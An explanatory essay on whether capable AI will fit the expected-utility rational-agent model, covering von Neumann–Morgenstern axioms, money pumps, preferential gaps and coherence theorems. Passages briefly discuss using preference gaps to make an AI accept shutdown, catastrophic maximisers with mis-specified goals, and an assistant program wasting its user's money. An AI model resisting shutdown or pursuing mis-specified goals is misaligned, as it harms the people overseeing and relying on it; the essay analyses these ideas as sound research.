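# Is intelligence a form of rationality, and should aligned AI be a rational agent?

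## The rational-agent model and the two questions asked of it

Decision theory is the mathematical study of choice, and most of it centers on one model of a rational agent. The agent has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. It always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists have long used this rational-agent model to describe people, and many AI alignment researchers use it too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment as the technical project of making AI systems behave dependably in line with what some person or group values. Alignment researchers have used the model both to predict how very capable systems will behave and to specify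 how a safe one should work. An argument for one of these uses may not support the other.

### Beliefs, utilities and a rule of choice

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the arithmetic with a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. She assigns utility 5 to staying dry but carrying an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

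If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, she ranks the outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. Applying the model therefore requires the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as a ranking of outcomes. It is not obvious where those sizes could come from, since people's wishes don't come with numbers attached.

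In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a mathematician and an economist, showed how to get them from preferences among gambles. A gamble, or lottery in their vocabulary, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. They placed four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
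- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in its ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B each with the same chance of some third thing leaves the agent's ranking of the two as it was.

An agent is usually called coherent if its preferences and beliefs satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Coherence in this technical sense does not mean acting sensibly in general.

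### A worked example

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. We can set the utilities u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, since these two numbers are arbitrary, like the numbers for freezing and boiling on a thermometer. Then u(B) must equal the lottery's expected utility, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

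The agent next chooses between B and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.6, so the agent must prefer B.

The same answer follows from the axioms without any utilities. Both gambles can be treated as draws from the same ten tickets. Six tickets give A in either gamble, and three give C in either. The last ticket gives A in the 70/30 gamble and C in the 60/40 gamble. By Independence, the nine shared tickets don't affect the comparison, and since the agent prefers A to C, it prefers the 70/30 gamble. B is exactly as good as the 70/30 gamble, so by Transitivity the agent also prefers B to the 60/40 gamble. An agent that took the 60/40 gamble anyway would violate an axiom.

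Utilities of 20, 17 and 10 would represent the same preferences, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius can represent the same temperatures. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes none of the agent's choices. The meaningful information is that B lies seven tenths of the way from C to A. The figure 0.7 has no meaning by itself, and comparing it with another agent's 0.7 doesn't show which of them cares more.

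### What the theorem proves, and what it leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The mathematics is not in dispute, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a version of the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. In the theorem, each lottery's probabilities are given, but in real decisions they seldom are. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach by deriving both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from a longer list of axioms about its preferences.

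The theorem does not restrict what the agent wants. Its utility function may rank outcomes by other people's welfare or by the number of paperclips in the world. Coherence concerns only how the agent's preferences relate to one another, so a machine's makers cannot tell from its coherence whether its goals are good.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also did not show that a rational agent has to satisfy the axioms. Each axiom needs its own argument, and philosophers have contested all four. Completeness matters most for AI design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to the age of sixty. Someone may have no preference between these options, and may still have none if the first improves to three more people learning to read. A lack of preference that persists when one option gets slightly better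 is called a preferential gap. It differs from exact indifference, because any improvement would break an exact tie.

Whether such a gap is possible depends partly on what "preference" means. Some economists identify preference with choice, so a person who must choose always reveals a preference, and Completeness holds automatically. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and many of them see no reason why a rational person must have a judgment about every pair of things. The usual fallback is the weaker requirement that the person's missing preferences could be filled in without violating the other axioms.

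The best-known defence of Transitivity is that a trader could drain money from anyone who violates it. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would refuse any gamble between ten dollars and death, however small the chance of dying, but they would take such a gamble by crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

The most famous counterexample is to Independence and comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version uses a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400, with the rest paying nothing. But the two choices differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 under either option in the first choice and nothing under either option in the second. By Independence, those tickets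 should not affect a person's preference. No utility function fits both preferences, yet it is hard to call the people who hold them mistaken, because they have a reason to reject the gamble in the first choice: it adds a one-in-a-hundred risk of getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain.

Describing the outcomes in more detail can remove any of these violations. If "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for sure" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing", the Allais choices satisfy Independence. Without limits on such redescription, every pattern of behaviour counts as coherent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even an "agent" that does nothing can count as maximising some utility function. A forecast that future AI will be coherent therefore rules out some behaviour only if the forecaster specifies in advance what counts as the same outcome.

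### Acting as if, and having the machinery

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. This doesn't show that anything inside it stores utilities or multiplies them by probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, draw an analogy with a bank machine, which can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

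Meacham and Weisberg also describe a stranger case, in which Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his behaviour, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in peril and believes that a certain course of action would do it, but he keeps acting to protect her. The theorem still assigns him his old utilities, because it works from his preferences alone. Perhaps no mind could get into such a state, but ruling it out requires a psychological claim that links desires to choices, and they argue that the theorem does not supply one.

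Decision theorists disagree about how literally to take utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists Maurice Allais among those who think utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire. Kenneth Arrow, John Harsanyi and most economists today regard it as a convenient way to represent preferences.

Economists can often ignore the difference between acting as if one had a goal and actually having one, but it matters when predicting how a machine will behave in untested circumstances. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which behaves as if it wanted a room at a certain temperature. If its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will chill the room, cooling it more the colder it gets. The as-if description was accurate only while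 the wiring stayed the same. A system that contained a goal and a working model of its surroundings could notice the change and adjust.

We can infer more about an agent's mechanism from its behaviour if the agent is broadly competent. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that choose nearly optimally across a wide range of changes to their environment when told about each change. If we know such an agent's utility function, we can use its choices alone to work out an approximately correct causal model of the parts of the world that matter to that utility. The theorem does not show whether or how the agent represents this model internally. If the utility function is also unknown, we cannot recover both it and the model from behaviour, because many combinations of goal and world-model produce the same choices.

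### Intelligence and rationality

People who forecast AI mostly use "intelligence" to mean performance across many tasks. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Levine reports that the time horizon on a suite of software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. Rationality, in the decision theorist's sense, is consistency of belief and choice.

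Coherence and capability can easily occur separately. A ten-line program that ranks three flavours of ice cream and always picks the highest-ranked one on offer is coherent, but it can do nothing else. A system could also write excellent software while preferring one outcome to another on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday, and this inconsistency would not show up in its time horizon.

Levine gives two reasons to expect more intelligent agents to be more coherent. First, an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that brings it back to where it started, only poorer, so competition may over time favour agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. Second, the dominant method for training AI agents is reinforcement learning, which gives a system's actions a numerical reward and strengthens whatever scores well, so the training includes an objective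 from the start.

Both reasons are weaker than they look. The first kind of selection works only if someone is in a position to exploit the inconsistency. On the second, Levine himself adds that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. He also considers the classical model's assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback. No real machine can update every belief exactly and then search an exponentially large space of possible futures. A more intelligent system might come closer to the ideal, or it might get its results from better shortcuts that are not coherent.

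Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and reject an inference that alignment researchers have traditionally drawn. The inference is that if rationality requires maximising expected utility, and intelligence implies rationality, then any sufficiently intelligent agent that acts on human values must eventually turn those values into a utility function. Each of the two premises can be challenged separately.

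### Prediction and design

The two uses of the rational-agent model in alignment correspond to two questions. The first is whether capable AI systems will fit the model, a prediction that evidence about training, competition and the behaviour of actual systems can inform. The second is whether people who want an aligned AI should build it to fit the model, a design choice that depends on which kind of system would be safer and serve people better.

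The study of human choice has a similar split. Expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many everyday situations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the theory acknowledges, but this does not settle whether people ought to choose by it. Machines raise a further question, because someone who regards the model as the ideal of rational choice might still not want to build a powerful machine that follows it.

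Work on AI often addresses both questions at once. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that utility functions fit the stated choices of language models better as the models grow, which is evidence for the prediction. It also proposes a design that keeps the rational-agent model but rewrites the utilities to reflect the values of a citizens' assembly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) focuses more on design. It generalises AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, to other utility functions, partly because for alignment "we may desire a modular and user-specifiable utility function".

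Suppose a student with a preferential gap between medicine and music consults an AI careers adviser. If the prediction is right, training gives every sufficiently capable adviser a complete ranking of careers. An adviser that ranks medicine higher will tend to steer her towards it, perhaps only by mentioning it first, before she has formed a view of her own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give this kind of steering as a reason to want AI that keeps people's preferences as incomplete as they are. A reader persuaded by them could accept that training will produce complete rankings and still object to designing AI that has them.

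Suppose instead that training produces advisers with no stable ranking, whose recommendations shift with the wording of the question. The prediction would then be false, but an adviser built around an explicit utility function might still be a good design, because staff at the student's university could read the function and correct it.

The answer to one question can still constrain the answer to the other. If every sufficiently capable system inevitably became coherent, an adviser built with gaps in its preferences would lose those gaps as it improved, and only safety measures that work on utility maximisers would be worth having. Much early alignment research was based on that assumption. If the pressure towards coherence is weak, or if builders can resist it without giving up too much, they have more designs to choose from.

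## The argument that inconsistent preferences can be exploited

One well-known argument for expecting advanced AI to fit the rational-agent model is that any other way of choosing wastes resources. It relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, which is a course of action that some available alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats. The argument runs:

1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
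2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) traces the argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, with developing it. The argument assumes nothing about how engineers build an AI or what goals it has, so if it works, it applies even to systems that nobody has designed yet.

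### Money pumps and Dutch books

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A and pays a trader a dollar to swap A for C. It then pays a dollar to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. The agent now has A again and has lost three dollars. Refusing every trade would have left it with A and the money, so its strategy was dominated. Philosophers call this kind of sequence a money pump. Any consistent ranking of the three options would have prevented the loss.

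Inconsistent beliefs can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. She regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she gets back $1.00 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If she were 40% confident of each, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect a dollar. In general, if her two prices are p and q, the bookmaker gains p + q − 1 by selling her both tickets and 1 − (p + q) by buying both from her, so she is safe only if p + q = 1.

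In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a general theorem about agents that will buy or sell a bet on any event at a price equal to their degree of belief. If such an agent's degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability, some finite set of bets, each of which the agent considers fair, guarantees it a loss. The axioms require that no probability is negative, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Later mathematicians proved the converse, that no such set of bets exists if the agent's degrees of belief satisfy the axioms.

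Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses similar bets to support the rule for conditional probabilities. Its example can be restated in terms of the weather. A bookmaker thinks rain is 60% likely and that, if it rains, a cricket match is 70% likely to be cancelled. He should price a $1 bet on rain and cancellation together at 0.6 × 0.7 = $0.42, but he prices it at $0.20. A customer sells him ten tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, for $6 in total, and ten that each pay $1 if the match is cancelled, for $7, which she will refund if it stays dry. She also buys ten $1 tickets on the combination for $2. If it stays dry, she gains $4. If it rains and the match goes ahead, she has taken $13, spent $2 and paid out $10, so she gains $1. If it rains and the match is cancelled, she pays out another $10 but collects $10 on the combination, so she again gains $1.

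### Yudkowsky's case for expected utility

Yudkowsky argues that an AI would have a reason to follow expected utility besides its popularity with academics, which is that an agent that departs from it does worse by its own standards. In one of his examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges would make all her trades worthwhile.

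The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Setting aside complications from projects too large for what remains of his budget, his spending must be consistent with some fixed price per life. Otherwise he could save more lives by moving money from one project to another. His choices will look as if he had such a price in mind, though he may never think of one and may find the idea offensive.

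Yudkowsky also constructs a money pump for the choices that Maurice Allais made famous. A woman prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss will give her nothing on heads and, on tails, whichever of the first two options a switch selects. The switch starts on the certain $1 million. Before the toss, this setting gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and the other gives her a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch. When the coin lands tails, her choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She has then spent two cents to return to the original setting.

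This pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If the woman foresaw that she would move the switch back, she could keep her first penny. Yudkowsky calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments, not proofs. He refers readers to the mathematical literature for the theorems, which he describes as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure".

His conclusion about AI is also more cautious than the three-line argument. He accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. But a very capable machine might be incoherent only in ways too subtle for people to notice, in which case they would do best to model it as coherent.

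### What the theorems assume

*Coherence theorems*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, describes the kind of theorem the argument relies on: if no consistent ranking fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following dominated strategies. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that none of the theorems people cite proves that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such strategies.

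| Theorem | What it proves | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and Savage's | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility | Neither mentions dominated strategies |
| De Finetti's | An agent whose beliefs violate the probability axioms will accept bets that guarantee a loss | It restricts beliefs and leaves preferences free |
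| Cox's | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It leaves preferences free and doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Wald's complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

Defenders of coherence theorems replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that short summaries in English often omit some. One compared the dispute to Arrow's theorem, which is still a theorem about voting even though some voting systems escape it by violating its assumptions. Once the missing assumptions are stated, both sides accept the mathematical result that an agent that has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximising expected utility.

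This reply successfully defends the theorems, but it doesn't support the forecast that AI will have complete preferences, because it assumes completeness from the start. One defender offered a short proof that an agent must have transitive preferences if nobody can money-pump it and it can name a price for switching between any two possible worlds. But an agent that can name a price for every switch already has complete preferences.

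Money pumps might still supply what the theorems lack. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a separate money-pump argument for each axiom. His arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness, so the case for expected utility depends heavily on his argument for Completeness.

### Trading with a preferential gap

That pump is designed to exploit preferential gaps. The student with a gap between medicine and music, for example, has a place at a medical school (A). The alternatives are a place at a music college (B) and the same medical place with a dollar less in scholarship money (A−). She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. Someone offers to swap her A for B, and she doesn't object. He then offers to swap B for A−, and again she doesn't object. She ends up with A− when she could have kept A.

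Exact indifference between A and B would have protected her, because she would then have preferred B to A− and refused the second swap.

The student could have refused either swap without going against any preference, so her preferences allowed this loss but did not require it. Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps should never choose an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. Once the student has given up A, this rule forbids A−, so she keeps B and loses nothing.

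The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule did force the student to keep B when she preferred A−. Then B would be worse than A−, which is worse than A, so everything she could get by giving up A would be worse than A. She would have foreseen this and kept A. If she did not know about the later trades, her ignorance might still make her lose out, but the same could happen to someone with complete preferences.

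An agent can follow a dominated strategy by missing gains as well as by taking losses. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested that an agent with gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers. This rule blocks the pump but can make the agent miss gains. Suppose the second swap offers A+, the medical place with an extra dollar. The student would refuse to give up A for B, and so would never reach A+.

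Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid both problems. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never chooses to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans. It may pick any plan that it still finds acceptable and that was not worse at an earlier stage than another plan it still finds acceptable. In the original case, the student rules out the plan that ends in A−, because keeping A is better. If the second swap offers A+ instead, she rules out keeping A. She can still choose music in both cases.

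Petersen proves that agents who plan ahead with this rule are opportunistic, including when chance events affect the outcome. The proof requires only that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. These agents violate Completeness, so they cannot be represented as maximising expected utility, yet they follow no dominated strategy. The first premise of the argument is therefore false as a general claim.

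Gustafsson objects that whether a choice is rational should depend only on what the agent can still reach, so it is irrational to let a past option affect a present choice. When the student compares B with A−, A is no longer available, and nothing still on offer is better than A−. Thornley replies that even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, the forecast depends on a different claim, that advanced AI will in fact ignore the options it has turned down. An AI with a good memory could easily take them into account, and it would have a reason to, since doing so protects it from the pump.

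### Whether agents would close their gaps

Under Thornley's rule, once the student has turned down A, she will always choose B over A−, as if she preferred B. After enough trades, her choices might look like those of someone with complete preferences.

Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices are coming. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the choice of direction was still arbitrary. If unexpected options appear later, the rule can close some of the gaps in the agent's ranking, but he proves a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as medical places and music places, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. Then, however many choices the agent faces, the choice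 will remain arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups.

Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the start, because Petersen's agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

For example, suppose a coin toss will decide the student's options. On heads she will choose between A and B, and on tails between B and A+. She might plan to take A on heads and B on tails. She could instead plan to take B on heads and A+ on tails, which gives her the same chances of medicine and music, with an extra dollar if she gets medicine. The second plan seems better, even though she has no preference between what the two plans would give her, however the coin lands.

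Philosophers call cases like this opaque sweetening. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that she is rationally required to prefer the second plan, because it gives her the same chances, but of outcomes she prefers. They reject the rival principle that she may choose any gamble that is guaranteed not to give her a worse outcome.

If they are right, the student should reject her first plan. She has three others: music either way, medicine either way, or B on heads and A+ on tails. Unlike the rejected plan, each of these fits some complete ranking of the options. If she follows one of them, her choices won't reveal that she has a gap.

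Petersen answers that following one plan does not show that an agent has a complete ranking, because it might choose differently if it faced the same options afresh. But Wentworth's objection matters to designers who want to use gaps in an AI's preferences to make it accept being shut down, because they need the gaps to show in its behavior. Wentworth and Petersen did not settle whether the gaps would. The original argument still fails, because an agent that keeps its gaps and picks a plan arbitrarily avoids dominated strategies.

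A related reply is that agents with gaps in their preferences would profit from closing them. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, presents this view in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. The example is a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, which accepts a deal only if neither of them objects. One deal would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. The market rejects both, because each makes one trader worse off. Together, the deals would give Alice two more peppers and leave Bob with as many mushrooms as before. Nobody can pump money out of this market, but it misses a certain gain.

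Soares expects competent traders to accept both deals and share the profit, with Alice giving Bob one of her peppers. In the dialogue, Wentworth responds that many real systems, including financial markets and the organs of the body, resist money pumps but still miss gains of this kind. Soares agrees about existing systems but doesn't expect very powerful AI to pass up free resources.

Even if Soares is right about powerful AI, such an AI would not need complete preferences. Alice and Bob only need to see that the two deals together are better than no deal, which they can do without deciding how many of Alice's peppers are worth one of Bob's mushrooms. Petersen's agents, which compare whole plans, would also make both deals.

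Some critics argue more modestly that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, someone could build an equally capable and probably simpler one without them. That may well be true, but it is a claim about which designs are easy to build or likely to emerge from training, and it needs separate evidence.

### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

Bales suspects that the money pump for Completeness does work when the aim is to model how an AI will behave. He rejects the wider argument for other reasons, starting with Continuity. An agent violates Continuity if, for example, it prefers A to B and B to C, but will not accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A instead of B. Such an agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and also to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. It gets something for its penny each time, so the loss is not guaranteed, though paying may look foolish.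 An AI that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad might behave this way, and Bales sees no clear reason why a capable AI could not.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. Mathematicians have models of choice that don't require Continuity, and a forecaster could also keep the axiom as a simplifying assumption.

Bales's doubts about the second premise, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, are more serious. The case for it is that developers, market competition and AI systems themselves will all push AI to become more competent, and that being exploitable makes a system less competent. Yet company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three proposals X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards keep voting this way, presumably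 because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

To run a money pump, someone has to know about the agent's inconsistency, want to exploit it and control the goods involved. That person could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, and these work on perfectly coherent agents too. Coherence also has drawbacks. Removing inconsistencies takes effort that could go into making the AI better at spotting fraud, and exact maximisation can require an infeasible amount of computation.

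An AI might even have reason not to make its successor coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to B, B to C and therefore A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the first AI prefers C.

Finally, Bales points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if we redescribe the outcomes enough. Even someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might value each one most at a different time. A forecaster therefore has to say what kinds of things the AI will care about, but the argument was attractive because it seemed to work without that knowledge.

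Bales accepts a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation will push AI towards behaving more like an expected utility maximiser than it otherwise would, especially in situations it often faces or where others are likely to exploit it. He does not say how close this pressure will bring AI to maximising expected utility. He recommends using expected utility theory as one model of advanced AI among several, alongside game theory and less formal accounts of goals.

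### A theorem without a trader

In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) answer two of these objections: that nobody will bother to run the money pump, and that any behaviour maximises some utility function. They consider an agent that moves through a series of states. At each step it sees the whole state of its world and picks an action, which determines the next state. Only the final state has value.

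Suppose the agent can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and can reach either of two prize rooms, X and Y, from each. It goes to X if it enters by the front door and to Y if it enters by the side door. If this policy is optimal, X must be worth at least as much as Y, because the agent chose X when it could have had Y. By the same reasoning, Y must be worth at least as much as X, so the two are worth the same. If inconsistent choices like this link all the possible final states, directly or through a chain, the policy can be optimal only if every final state has the same value, in which case the agent's choices make no difference.

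The proof involves no trader or bets. It also assumes that the agent gets no value from anything that happens along the way, so one can't avoid the result by redescribing the agent's goals. If the agent could value its own actions, any policy would be optimal for some set of values. Wentworth and Lorell expect a similar result for agents that are only close to optimal.

The theorem covers only a narrow case. It leaves out uncertainty about the current state, and *A simple toy coherence theorem* acknowledges that adding this would break the proof. In the comments, Steve Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, pointed out that the theorem is empty if the agent always starts in the same place and only one path leads to each final state. The same is true if each state contains a record of how the agent got there, since "room X by the front door" and "room X by the side door" then count as different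 outcomes. One commenter called his point "technically correct". Byrnes considers the objection mostly irrelevant in practice, because people can usually reach the same measurable outcome by several routes.

The theorem does not settle the dispute over Completeness either. Its test is whether a policy is optimal for some assignment of numbers to final states, and any such assignment ranks every pair of states. If the student takes A when the alternative is B, B when the alternative is A+, and A+ when the alternative is A, her policy is optimal only if all three have the same number. But she never takes something she considers worse than the alternative.

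The theorem does show that if an agent has a complete ranking of distant outcomes and chooses well to achieve the ones it prefers, it cannot keep making inconsistent choices between them along the way. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that if an incoherent system maximises anything, it must be mostly pursuing short-range objectives. An AI that aimed only to answer the current question well could therefore be highly capable without having coherent preferences about the state of the world next year.

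## What pushes a system towards pursuing outcomes

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can show that an agent is inconsistent only because it assumes that the agent values nothing except the final state of its world. Without a restriction of this kind, we can't predict anything about what an AI will do from the claim that it maximises expected utility. The best-known version of this objection is in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018). Shah agrees with Yudkowsky that a machine much more intelligent than people will look to them like an expected utility maximiser. But he denies that it must be goal-directed, meaning roughly that it reliably acts to bring about certain outcomes in the world across varied circumstances.

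### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's argument uses a utility function U that any system maximises, whatever it does. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be the system's next action. U(h, a) is 1 if a is the action the system would in fact take after h, and 0 otherwise. After ten steps the system has scored 10, while any course of action that departs from its actual behaviour even once scores 9 or less.

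The construction works for a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a long list of randomly generated moves. No trader can money-pump the twitching robot, because it is hard to say that the robot prefers one thing to another.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because most of its axioms concern choices between lotteries. But an observer who watches only one history never sees the system make such a choice. The axioms then require only a transitive ranking of histories, which the observer can supply by placing the history that happened above the ones that didn't. Someone who already has probabilities and a ranking of outcomes can use the theorem as advice, but it is no reason to think that a particular machine has a ranking.

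Shah answers the objection that twitching robots are not intelligent by arguing that a machine could contain an excellent model of how the world will develop, and of how to change it, without its actions depending on that model. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but this means the forecast depends on what people build and not on intelligence alone. He expects a machine with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because an explicit function has to be fairly simple, and simple functions are especially likely to produce goals.

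The distinction matters to the familiar argument that a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns 1 to good histories and 0 to bad ones, but mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. This small error is harmless. Shah thinks the argument applies to functions that get a high-level concept wrong, such as whether people care about their experiences reflecting reality. Those functions all describe agents with goals.

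### Utilities over states of the world

Utility maximization rules out some behaviour once we restrict what the utilities can depend on. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a row of five squares, numbered −2 to 2, and takes two steps, each to the left or to the right. It has four routes. Left-left ends on −2, right-right ends on 2, and left-right and right-left both end on 0. If the robot's utilities can depend on the whole history, any of the four routes can be its sole favourite. If they depend only on where it ends up, left-right and right-left must have the same utility, and a robot that gave up something of value to take one rather than the other would not fit the model.

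The restriction also lets us predict what a system will do in new circumstances. If the robot likes square 0 best and someone blocks its first step to the left, it will go right and come back. Switching to another means in this way is a large part of what people mean when they say that a system is pursuing an outcome. If the robot had utilities over histories, we couldn't predict what it would do, because the blocked route creates a new history, which could have any utility.

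The axioms don't require the restriction, and Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's utilities will concern snapshots of the world. Snapshots also leave out much that people care about. Whether an election was fair depends on how the votes were cast as well as on who holds office afterwards. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris.

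Theorists usually assume that a system pursues outcomes, as Wentworth and Lorell do. Steve Omohundro, in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, makes this part of his definition of artificial intelligence, a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". For the assumption to hold for a real system, something in the system's history has to make it pursue outcomes.

### Becoming more coherent from a mixed start

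In a reply to Shah written for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace thinks coherence arguments imply some pressure on systems to become goal-directed. She points out that Shah's argument concerns logical possibility, while a forecast needs probabilities. Even if every pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, some patterns are more likely to arise than others.

She also argues that coherence depends on whether a system's behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes that she cannot attend. An observer could call this coherent by supposing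 that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if the program actually prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change.

Preferences of this kind need a basis in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happily sitting and talking. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second car is much more likely to drive off eventually.

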